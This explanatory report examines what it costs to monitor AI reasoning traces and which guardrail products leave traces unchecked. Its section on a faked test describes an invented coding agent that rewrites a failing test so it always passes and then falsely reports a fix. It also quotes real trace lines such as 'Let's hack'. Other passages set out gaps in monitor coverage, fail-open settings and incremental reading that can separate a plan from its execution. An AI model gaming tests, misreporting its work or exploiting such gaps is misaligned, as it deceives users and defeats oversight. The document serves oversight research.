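# Commercial pressure to leave AI reasoning traces unmonitored

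## What is a reasoning trace, and what does it mean to monitor one?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Most of the leading AI systems are now reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write a trace before responding. The trace matters for safety because it can contain things that the answer leaves out, including plans to cheat on a task or to mislead the person who set it. Monitoring a trace means having an automated system, the monitor, read it and flag suspected misbehaviour. The monitor is often a second language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as common practice, with the monitor reading the first model's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

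All this reading takes computing power and time, and a reasoning model often writes far more working than answer.

### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, a model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes reasoning tokens, in which it may restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and drop the approach if it fails. Then it writes the answer or, if it is working as an agent, makes a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for other software to run a program, edit a file or search the web. The result comes back as more text, the model may write further reasoning about it, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide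 for its Claude models, treats this sequence as a single turn. The trace of a long task is therefore split up between the tool calls.

Before reasoning models existed, people could get a model to reason aloud by adding "think step by step" to the prompt. The resulting text was less revealing than a reasoning model's trace because, as OpenAI explained in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a chat model has to follow the same rules of helpfulness and harmlessness in that text as in anything else it writes. Developers train reasoning models differently, with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's final results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring results more likely. In the plain form of this method, the score ignores the trace. Text in the trace survives training if it helps the model reach a good answer, whether or not it looks good, so a plan that would lower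 the score if it appeared in the answer can remain in the trace.

The architecture of current models also gives a reason to expect useful information in the trace. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Information cannot travel from a later layer back to an earlier one unless the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again, so a calculation with enough consecutive steps has to go through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) likens the trace to working memory and distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to reason in text from tasks on which it only tends to. Monitoring is more robust when the model needs the text, because a tendency to use it can fade. But a model that needs its trace may still hide the incriminating part of its reasoning, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*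 (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, points out that a necessary trace can set out the wrong derivation.

### A faked test

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that adds up invoices. The programmer wants all 40 of the project's automated tests to pass, but one, which checks rounding to the nearest cent, fails. The agent edits the function twice without success. Its trace then reads: "I can't find the rounding bug. I could rewrite the test so that it always passes. The user will only look at the total." The agent opens the test file, replaces the check with one that cannot fail, and runs the tests again. In its answer, it says it fixed the rounding error and that all 40 tests pass.

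The agent has both hacked its reward and shown deceptive intent. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and here the score is the number of passing tests. Deceptive intent is a plan to make someone believe something the model's own reasoning treats as false. Either can occur alone. If the agent had admitted in its answer that it disabled the rounding test, it would have hacked the score without deceiving anyone. An agent that repaired the function properly but hid the fact that it had deleted a colleague's file would have deceived the programmer without gaming any test. Models do not always write out their plans this plainly, but Korbak and colleagues cite "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples from real traces.

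Harmful content is a separate problem. It is text that does damage through what it contains, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. Most guardrails exist to catch it. A guardrail is a filter, often sold as a service, that checks prompts or responses against content rules. It would let the invoice agent's answer through, because a polite sentence about rounding doesn't break those rules. A company can therefore run a guardrail on every message and still have nothing that checks for faked tests.

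### What a monitor can read, and when it can act

Evidence of the faked test may exist in three places. The trace contains the plan. The record of actions and the final answer contain the edit to the test file and the false claim. The model's internal states, the numerical values that pass through its layers as it runs, may carry some sign of what it is doing, and developers can look for it with an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those values. A careful monitor might catch this agent from its actions and answer alone by comparing the edit with the claim. But programmers often change test files for good reasons, so the monitor would have to guess the purpose of the edit, which the agent wrote explicitly in the trace. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and answers in almost every setting it studied.

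A monitor may also receive a processed version of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four tiers of access: internal states, the raw trace, a summarised or filtered version of it, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may omit hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For the invoice task, the summary "investigated the rounding failure and updated the tests" would be accurate but useless to a monitor.

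Li and colleagues also insist that a visible trace is not necessarily faithful or monitorable. A faithful trace reflects the computation that produced the output. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe, so it depends on both the monitor and the model. A weak monitor can miss misbehaviour that the model describes plainly in its trace, and even the best monitor cannot recover a plan from the text if the model never wrote it down.

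The timing of monitoring matters as much as access to the trace. Inline monitoring checks a response or action before its release. In the invoice case, the monitor would read the trace and the proposed edit while the test file was still intact, and it could block the edit, substitute a safer action or call in a person. The agent has to wait for each check, and on a task with hundreds of tool calls those waits may add up. After-the-fact monitoring checks stored records after the response or action has gone out. The agent doesn't have to wait, but by the time of the check the programmer may have put the code into use and sent customers the wrong invoices. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has worked this way. IT Brief Australia reported that it reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, and that faster review could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.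 Half an hour is soon enough to undo a bad edit but too late to stop an agent from uploading a private file.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose the agent attempts the invoice task 1,000 times and fakes the test in 20 of those runs. The monitor flags 15 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 honest runs.

- Recall, the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor catches, is 15/20, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is 49/980, or 5%.

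Someone must now review 64 flagged runs, fewer than a quarter of which involve real misbehaviour. That share falls sharply as misbehaviour gets rarer. If the agent faked the test in only 2 runs out of 1,000, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every one or two real catches. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where the model can easily try again. False alarms are a bigger problem when people have to review each one.

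Both rates describe only the runs that the monitor examines. Coverage is the share of a model's traffic that the monitor examines. If the company checks one run in ten, chosen at random, it can expect to catch 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%, of the fakes. That is one or two of the original 20, even though the monitor is as accurate as before. Coverage is also the figure that a company can cut most directly to save money.

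### Who can see the trace, and who pays for it

Up to four parties are involved when someone uses a reasoning model. The provider runs the model and can see the raw trace. A cloud platform may resell access, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service, which offers Claude and, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* page, OpenAI's models. The deployer uses the model in a product or workflow, and the end user reads the answer. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, when OpenAI's own staff use its coding agents, OpenAI is both provider and deployer.

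When a provider withholds the raw reasoning trace, only the provider can monitor it, and outside deployers have to rely on summaries, actions and answers. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw trace. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that Anthropic's servers can decode when the conversation continues. OpenAI also offers only summaries. However, the model marketplace OpenRouter says in its guide to *Reasoning Tokens* that most of the models it lists return their reasoning.

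Customers normally pay for the trace whether or not they can read it. This began with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes new "reasoning tokens" that were absent from the response but counted and billed as output. Anthropic and Google bill the same way, and AWS's *Extended thinking* guide gives the same rule for Claude on Bedrock. Asking Anthropic to leave out the summary of the trace makes the answer start sooner but does not lower the bill.

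Unseen reasoning can make up most of a model's output. A sample response in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, of which 312 (90%) are reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample with 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 (86%). These samples are illustrations from manuals, not measurements of real traffic. OpenAI says responses usually use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At OpenAI's September 2026 list price for GPT-6 Astra, $50 per million output tokens, the output in its sample would cost 5.9 cents, including 5.1 cents for reasoning the customer never sees. If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay for the reasoning and get no answer.

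Monitoring takes further computing power because another system has to process what the model wrote. OpenAI said its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### A useful but fragile opportunity

The best-known case for reading traces is a position paper that Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller organisations. They called trace monitoring an imperfect but valuable extra layer of safety. They also called it fragile, because the readability of traces is largely a by-product of how companies train models today. Much heavier reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from plain English. Training a model to write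 acceptable-looking reasoning could make the trace a poorer guide to how the model reaches its decisions. New architectures might carry out long reasoning in internal states, without producing text. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. They took no position on whether to show traces to users, since publicity might push companies to clean up the text for legal or reputational reasons.

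Later work has supported both parts of that judgement. In December 2025 OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It also described a "monitorability tax", in which a developer can often get more readable reasoning by running a smaller model for longer, but has to use more computing power or give up some capability. By September 2026 the paper's co-authors disagreed about whether OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In November OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded, from admittedly imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, reported in December that many of the properties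 that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Most of this research concerns whether traces will stay readable. Whether anyone reads them is a separate, commercial question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, warned that "technical and commercial pressures" could end this ability to see a model's reasoning, but it did not explain how the commercial pressure would work. Price and delay are the obvious candidates, but a trace may also go unread because the deployer has no access to it, or because a company bought a content filter and assumed that was enough. The remaining questions are whether the cost and delay of checking in fact lead companies to leave reasoning traces unmonitored, how much misbehaviour they miss as a result, and whether checking could ever pay for itself.

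## What does it cost to check every reasoning trace?

In a worked example using late-2026 list prices and assumed token counts, having one frontier model check another's reasoning trace and answer adds about 25% to the cost of a single request. Using a small model as the monitor adds about 3% or less. The added cost rises steeply when an agent takes dozens of steps and the monitor re-reads the whole history at each one. Checks also take time, count against request quotas and occupy chips that could be serving customers.

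### The bill for one answer

A company that uses a language model as its monitor pays for the tokens the monitor reads and the tokens it writes. The monitor reads the context (the prompt and any other material the agent received), the reasoning and the answer, and then writes a verdict. The two bills to compare are:

monitor's bill = (context + reasoning + answer tokens) × monitor's input price + verdict tokens × monitor's output price

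agent's bill = context tokens × agent's input price + (reasoning + answer tokens) × agent's output price

The relative cost of monitoring is the monitor's bill divided by the agent's. Both bills include the reasoning, but the agent's bill counts it as output and the monitor's counts it as input. Input is cheaper because a model can process the text it receives in parallel but has to write one token after another. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name, so reading a token with either model costs a fifth as much as writing one.

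Suppose a request has a 2,000-token prompt, 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, and the monitor writes a 200-token verdict. If the agent is Astra, the prompt costs 1.6 cents and the reasoning and answer cost 44 cents, for a total of 45.6 cents. A second copy of Astra acting as monitor reads all 13,000 tokens for 10.4 cents and writes its verdict for 0.8 cents. The check costs 11.2 cents, or about 25% of the agent's bill.

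Smaller monitors are far cheaper. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI charges 10 and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. AWS charges 7 and 20 cents for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a small open model for classifying text, according to its *Amazon Bedrock* price list.

| Monitor | Prompt and answer only | With the trace | Share of agent's bill, with the trace |
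|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.2¢ | 11.2¢ | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4¢ | 1.4¢ | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.04¢ | 0.14¢ | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.025¢ | 0.095¢ | 0.2% |

Adding the trace means checking 11,000 generated tokens instead of 1,000. The cost of a frontier monitor rises only three and a half times, because the company pays for the prompt and the verdict either way. For each extra reasoning token, the company pays the monitor's input price, on top of the agent's output price it has already paid to generate the token. With Astra as both agent and monitor, checking costs 20 cents for every dollar spent on reasoning. With Haiku as the monitor it costs 2.5 cents, and with Luna a quarter of a cent. Across-the-board price cuts don't change these ratios. Anthropic's frontier prices fell by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, for both input and output,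 so a company using Fable as both agent and monitor would save on both but spend the same share on monitoring.

The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of the verdict. A monitor that is itself a reasoning model may think at length before it decides, and the company pays for that thinking at the output price. The Astra check would cost 18.4 cents, or 40% of the agent's bill, if the monitor produced 2,000 tokens of thinking and verdict, and 50.4 cents, more than the agent's entire bill, if it produced 10,000.

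The relative cost of a check depends just as much on the agent's price. With Luna as the agent, the original task would cost 0.57 cents. A Haiku check would then cost about two and a half times as much as the task, and an Astra check about 20 times as much. Companies that choose a very cheap agent will find it hard to justify any monitor stronger than the agent.

The formula leaves out the monitor's instructions, which are the same for every check, and the wages of anyone who reviews flagged cases. It also uses list prices, but a provider monitoring its own models pays for chips and electricity instead, and large customers can negotiate discounts. The ratios are therefore a better guide than the amounts in cents.

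### How much of real traffic is reasoning?

A 10,000-token trace is plausible but far from universal. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, includes requests to DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The reasoning averaged up to four times the length of the answer, or up to about 80% of the output. The ratio clustered around two values, which the study attributes to some tasks calling for a fuller answer and others for a more concise one. Outsiders cannot see the raw traces of closed models, so Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* used billed output tokens as a proxy for the length of their reasoning.

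Hard problems produce long traces. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) sampled 100,000 items from a Meta collection of reasoning problems and found that 43% of the responses contained more than 5,000 reasoning tokens, although most of the prompts had only 50 to 150 tokens. But these were difficult questions, and customers ask for many other things.

Coding agents, by contrast, keep stopping to call tools, so each step adds a short output to a long and growing history. *TraceLab* (2026) studied real coding sessions and found a median output per step of 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for OpenAI's Codex, with about eight steps to a response. Nine in ten steps produced fewer than 1,700 tokens. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found a similar imbalance across many models. Inputs ran from about 100 to 100,000 tokens and outputs mostly from 10 to 1,000, and most requests had more input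 than output. DeepSeek R1 was an exception, with the highest ratio of output to input among the models the study singled out.

Reasoning can be most of what a model writes but only a small part of what a monitor has to read, because prompts can be long. Programming prompts on OpenRouter average more than 20,000 tokens, according to a summary of its usage data by Empirical Economics of AI. In the same data, reasoning models accounted for over half of usage by late 2025, though that is a share of traffic, not of output.

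For a 20,000-token prompt, assuming 800 tokens of reasoning, a 200-token answer and the same 200-token verdict, the agent costs 20 cents and the monitor 17.6 cents, almost 90% as much, with Astra in both roles and no discounts. A company with this kind of traffic might well decide that monitoring is too expensive, but leaving out the trace would cut the monitoring bill by less than 4%, to 17.0 cents, because most of the money goes on giving the monitor the context.

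### Guardrails that charge by length

Guardrail services usually charge by the number of characters in the text. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English. On that basis, the 1,000-token answer in the first example has 4,000 characters, and the answer and trace together have 44,000.

AWS bills Bedrock's guardrails in text units of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so a 5,600-character text counts as six units. Microsoft bills Azure AI Content Safety in "text records" of the same length and refers customers to a calculator for the price. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs puts the standard rate at $0.38 per 1,000 records. Alibaba Cloud's *Activation and billing overview* lists some checks as billed per segment of up to 3,000 characters and others per call, regardless of length.

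| Guardrail | Price | Answer only | Answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | 0.06¢ | 0.66¢ |
| Azure text check | $0.38 per 1,000 records | 0.15¢ | 1.67¢ |
| Alibaba custom check, basic | $8 per 10,000 segments | 0.16¢ | 1.20¢ |
| Alibaba text moderation | $6 per 10,000 calls | 0.06¢ | 0.06¢ |

The Alibaba segment figures apply only if the text being checked counts towards the length. This is unclear, because Alibaba's billing rules refer to the characters in the customer's "custom prompt", which may or may not include that text. The per-call figures apply only if the whole trace fits into one call.

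Including the trace multiplies the Bedrock and Azure charges by 11, but the larger Bedrock charge is still only 1.4% of the agent's 45.6-cent bill, and the Azure charge is 3.7%. With per-call pricing, the trace costs nothing extra. Guardrail prices therefore don't make traces too expensive to check for a frontier agent, though they may for a cheap one.

Charges grow faster when a company runs several policies, because AWS bills each filter separately. AWS's *GuardrailUsage*, the technical description of its usage record, has separate counts for content, topics, words, sensitive information and other policies. The bill is the number of text units multiplied by the sum of the filters' prices:

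guardrail bill = text units × (price of filter 1 + price of filter 2 + …)

AWS charges $0.15 per 1,000 units for a content filter, the same for a denied-topics filter, and $0.10 for a sensitive-information filter. Running all three on the answer and trace costs 1.76 cents, 29 times the price of running the content filter on the answer alone. AWS doesn't charge for filters that use word lists or match patterns such as account numbers.

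AWS gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that handles 1,000 queries an hour, each with a 200-character question and a 1,500-character response. Two filters cost $0.90 an hour. If every response also had a 10,000-token trace (an assumption AWS does not make), the same filters would cost $12.90 an hour.

Enkrypt AI, a smaller vendor, also charges separately for each detector, but text beyond about 102,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, is free. Its bias detector costs 5 credits per 4,096 characters, so checking the answer alone costs 5 credits and checking it with its trace costs 55.

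Prices this low are fairly recent. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics. Before the cuts, running both checks on the answer and the trace would have cost 7.7 cents instead of 1.3. But none of these prices includes a check for deception, and even the trace in which the invoice agent planned its lie might pass a content filter.

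### Agents that work for dozens of steps

An agent adds to its trace at every step, and an inline monitor has to judge each action in light of the earlier steps. Suppose a session has 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. A monitor that reads the trace once, at the end, reads 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens.

A monitor that re-reads the full history at every step reads 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second time and 100,000 the last time:

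2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens

That is 25.5 times as much reading. In general, re-reading multiplies the total by (n + 1)/2 for a session of n steps, so doubling the session length roughly quadruples the reading. The assumed step size is reasonable. In *TraceLab*'s data, Claude steps with 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of history added an average of 1,600 tokens, although the median was only about 800.

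Prompt caching removes most of this expense. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and $0.40 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the normal input price. Of the 2.55 million tokens, 2.45 million are repeats, which would cost $0.98 to read from the cache. Storing the other 100,000 would cost $1.00, for a total of $1.98, compared with $20.40 without caching.

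Incremental reading avoids the repetition by showing the monitor only the newest step. The table below includes 50 verdicts of 200 tokens each for every method that checks each step, and one verdict for the method that reads once at the end. It compares these methods with an Astra agent that also uses caching. The agent would cost about $3 to run, on the further assumption that it writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step.

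| How an Astra monitor reads the session | Cost | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, once at the end | $0.81 | about a quarter |
| Only the new step, every step | $1.20 | about two-fifths |
| Whole history every step, with caching | $2.38 | about four-fifths |
| Whole history every step, no caching | $20.80 | about seven times |

Even with caching, a frontier monitor that follows every step costs more than half as much as the agent. The single-request figure of 25% is too low for long sessions because much of the agent's own bill goes to reading history, so the monitor no longer saves money by reading what the agent had to write. A small monitor still keeps the cost down. With caching, Haiku would follow the whole session for about 42 cents.

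Both ways of saving have drawbacks. Caching saves money only until the stored text expires, after 30 minutes. If it expires near the end of a session while the agent waits for a slow program to finish, the monitor has to process up to 100,000 tokens again, which costs about another dollar. OpenAI sells 12-hour storage at twice the price.

Incremental reading can separate a plan from its execution. The invoice agent might plan its fake test in one step and edit the file two steps later. A monitor that sees only the edit would again have to guess its purpose. The monitor could keep notes, but these would be billed as output tokens. Rewriting a 1,000-token summary after each of the 50 steps would cost $2.00 in Astra's output tokens alone, slightly more than re-reading the entire history from the cache.

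### Quotas, chips and the price of speed

A company willing to pay for every check may still be unable to run them fast enough, because cloud services limit how quickly a customer can submit text. AWS raised its limits to 50 calls and up to 200 text units a second, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). At four text units per answer, that is enough to check 50 answers a second. Including the assumed trace brings each response to 44 units, which reduces the rate to between four and five responses a second. Checking the trace therefore adds well under a cent to the charge for each response, but cuts the number of responses the service can check per second by more than 90%.

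Other limits apply to requests. AWS's *Quotas* sets a default of 1,500 guardrail checks a minute for a newer interface and warns that AWS may refuse sudden bursts even from customers below their limit. AWS will raise some quotas if customers ask. Defra, the British environment department, says in its Azure guidance that the text-analysis service accepts at most 10,000 characters per request. The 44,000-character answer and trace would need five requests, so the filter would check only a fragment at a time.

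A monitor can also use up the agent's token quota. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes a per-model limit on tokens per minute that counts input and output together. In the first example, the agent uses 13,000 tokens and a monitor running on the same model uses 13,200. A customer already at the limit could run only about half as many tasks, although its cost per task would rise by only a quarter. Running the monitor on a different model would avoid this, because each model has its own limit.

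The quotas reflect a limited supply of chips. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* found that even modest numbers of reasoning requests can fill a chip's memory before they use its full computing power. The chip has to store intermediate values for every token so far, so long outputs take up a lot of memory. A monitor reading the same text also needs memory, though it finishes sooner if its verdict is short. But *A Year in LLM Serving* found that reading the input is still an important part of the cost of serving a model, even when writing the output takes most of the time. If a provider's chips are all busy, each check displaces work that a customer would have paid for.

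At OpenAI's prices, a check costs more the sooner the company needs the result. The 11.2-cent Astra check would cost 22.4 cents in fast mode, but 7.8 cents if the company can wait up to two hours and 6.7 cents if it can wait eight. Batch processing, which handles requests in bulk with no immediate reply, would cost 5.6 cents. OpenAI also sells an "Ultrafast" mode at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. The check would then cost 67.2 cents in that mode, more than the 45.6 cents for the agent's own work at standard speed. Anthropic likewise halves its prices for batches and doubles them for Fable 5.2's fast mode.

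A company that wants to save money therefore has a reason to monitor after the fact. It can read the whole trace for half the standard price or a quarter of the fast price, but the monitor will be too late to stop anything.

### Streaming and inline checks

Most chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. If an inline monitor has to check the complete response, the product cannot stream it.

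Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* describes how the company handles the conflict between streaming a response and checking it first. Cloudflare runs a gateway through which applications send requests to AI models. The gateway's guardrails use Llama Guard 3 8B, a small model that looks for categories of harmful content. They check and enforce rules on prompts whether or not the response will stream. If a developer streams a response through Cloudflare's REST API, the guardrail evaluates it and logs the result, but the user receives the whole stream even if the guardrail flags it. If the developer uses the gateway endpoints instead, Cloudflare holds back the response until it is complete, evaluates it and delivers it in one piece.

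The developer can stream responses and monitor them afterward, or monitor them inline without streaming. Someone who chose the REST API for unrelated reasons could turn on a guardrail and set it to block, yet it would block no streamed responses. Cloudflare plans to support streaming fully. Bifrost, another gateway, also collects a streamed response until it is complete when a customer applies Bedrock's guardrails to the output.

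Cloudflare says an evaluation usually delays each request by about half a second, or more for long texts, which it splits into chunks. That hardly matters for one answer, but it would add 25 seconds to a session in which an agent had to wait at each of 50 steps. A frontier monitor reasoning about a long trace would presumably be slower than an 8-billion-parameter filter.

For a chat model, holding back the answer until it is complete delays the user more than the half-second check does. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, the first words of a 1,000-token answer appear almost immediately without guardrails, but with buffering the user waits ten and a half seconds. A reasoning model with a 10,000-token trace already makes the user wait 100 seconds before the answer begins, so adding the same ten and a half seconds lengthens the wait by about a tenth. The provider could also have a monitor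 read the trace as the model writes it, which would finish most of the checking before the answer began. On these assumptions, delay is a weaker excuse for not checking the traces of slow reasoning models than for not checking the answers of fast chat models. Delay is a bigger problem for agents that take many short steps, because each action has to wait for its own check.

Delay also affects what happens when a guardrail fails. If Cloudflare's gateway gets no reply from the model that evaluates the text, it blocks the request if the developer has set any category to "block", but lets it through unchecked if the setting is "flag". Cloudflare says this prioritizes availability. Coverage can therefore drop when the monitoring system is overloaded, even if no one has decided to monitor less.

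### What OpenAI has spent in computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. This reasoning was done by Safety Reasoner, an internal model that judges content against written policies. If the total includes Safety Reasoner's own share, 16% of it equals 19% of everything else, close to the roughly 20% that OpenAI later gave for its expanded monitoring.

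The two numbers are for different work, though. Safety Reasoner looked for content that broke OpenAI's policies in areas such as biology and self-harm, not for cheating by agents. The 16% was also the top of a range. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing power, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Smaller, faster classifiers picked out the content that needed a closer look, so Safety Reasoner did not have to read everything, and in some cases it ran in the background so that users did not have to wait. OpenAI said this kind of reasoning takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to apply to all the content on a platform.

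## Which reasoning traces go unchecked, and is cost the reason?

OpenAI has said that safety reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply to everything, but it was discussing harmful content on a platform. Companies that exempt reasoning traces from checks give other reasons or none. NVIDIA cites false alarms, and Amazon offers no explanation. OpenAI has listed competition among its reasons for withholding raw traces from customers. Cost may still have influenced some of these choices, but the evidence for that is indirect.

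### NVIDIA's default setting

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for putting checks, called rails, around a language model. The deployer decides which rails check the prompts and which check the output. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's own Nemotron family, return the reasoning trace, enclosed in tags, in the same text as the answer. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, output rails in version 0.16 check only the answer unless the deployer changes the settings.

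NVIDIA's stated reason is that traces and their tags can trigger the guardrails even when the response is safe. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The trace might cover which pairs give off toxic gas and whether the user wants to make some, before the model writes a warning. The warning is harmless, but a filter applied to the trace would detect a discussion of making toxic gas. NVIDIA's sample check prompts a model to answer only yes or no to whether an output is "illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person". Such a crude check will struggle to distinguish reasoning about harmful behavior from the behavior itself.

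The guide doesn't mention cost as a reason for leaving the trace out of output-rail checks by default. A deployer can include the trace by changing one setting. Turning off a separate setting, which strips traces from NeMo's own internal tasks, also exposes the trace to the output rails. NVIDIA notes that users of Nemotron models can still receive the trace if they request detailed thinking, so under the default they may read text that no output rail has checked.

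As of version 0.18, the toolkit extracts the trace and stores it separately, where the deployer's own rules can check it. NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* acknowledges that traces may contain sensitive information or "problematic reasoning patterns" that need monitoring, but the deployer has to write the rule. One of NVIDIA's examples blocks a response if the trace contains "confidential" or "internal only". Another searches for phrases such as "trade secret". A third gives a moderating model the trace, the answer, and a policy against explicit, abusive and otherwise harmful messages. NVIDIA warns that these examples are for teaching and that deployers should adapt them before using them in a real product.

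None of the three would be likely to catch the invoice agent, because its plan to fake a test involves no trade secrets or abuse. A deployer worried about that would have to write a policy on deception and test it on many honest traces. The word searches don't call a model, so they cost almost nothing to run. For someone using NeMo, the obstacle to a basic trace check is the work of writing a good rule and dealing with its mistakes. The price of tokens matters only for a more ambitious check.

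### What the big cloud guardrails read

Amazon excludes reasoning traces from its Bedrock Guardrails content filters. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for prompts and model responses "(excluding reasoning content blocks)", which are the parts of a Bedrock response that hold the trace. AWS gives no reason for the exclusion. It is consistent with the design of the interface, since AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* lets a developer mark text or images for evaluation but has no category for reasoning.

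A deployer can get around this if the trace is visible. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes a way to send text to a guardrail without going through a model, so a deployer could copy the trace out of a response and submit it as ordinary output. AWS's *Concepts* describes a separate service that accepts text in a similar way and lets the deployer request different checks at each step of an agent's work. Its checks cover harmful content, prompt attacks (attempts to manipulate the model through its input) and personal information. The service returns scores but never blocks anything, so the deployer also has to write the code that acts on them. Deployers can therefore run content filters on a trace, but they would need another monitor to detect a faked test.

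Microsoft is less clear about whether its guardrails check reasoning traces. They can scan the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the output, which Microsoft defines as the final completion returned to the user. It doesn't say whether that includes reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, it probably does, because the model's trace arrives inside the text of the response and Microsoft's tutorial for R1 uses "completions" for both the reasoning and the answer. *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, Microsoft's catalogue entry for a later version of the model, says that a default filter reads prompts and completions, which suggests that the filter reads R1's trace. The raw reasoning of OpenAI's models on the same platform never appears in the response, and Microsoft's descriptions leave open whether the guardrails scan it.

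In the catalogue entry, Microsoft also warns that R1's reasoning may contain more harmful content than its final answer, and suggests that developers may want to suppress it in production. Hiding the reasoning from users is sensible, but a developer who deletes it leaves nothing for a monitor to read later. Microsoft's tutorial also suggests keeping only the final answers in the history of a long conversation, so a monitor that reads the history would miss the reasoning unless the developer saved it elsewhere.

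Microsoft's agent guardrails have gaps unrelated to reasoning traces. An agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, so a company with a strict model guardrail can lose some of its protection by giving the agent a looser one. Microsoft lists eight tools that support checks on tool calls, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation, and says the checks have no effect on other tools, so a company could configure a check on every tool call and still have none on the tool its agent uses most.

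Google's guardrail service, Model Armor, intercepts prompts before they reach a Gemini model and responses before they reach the customer's application. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* doesn't specify whether a response includes the model's thoughts or a summary of them. According to the same document, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unavailable in a region, temporarily unreachable or encounters an error. Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses, and describes the integration as built for high availability during connection failures. Cloudflare's gateway, by contrast, can be set to block whatever it can't evaluate.

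Amazon's guardrails exclude reasoning traces. Microsoft and Google leave it unclear whether theirs do, and neither gives cost as a reason to exclude them.

### OpenAI reads its own agents' traces

OpenAI monitors its own coding agents far more thoroughly than these products monitor customers' models. In March 2026 it said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of sessions.

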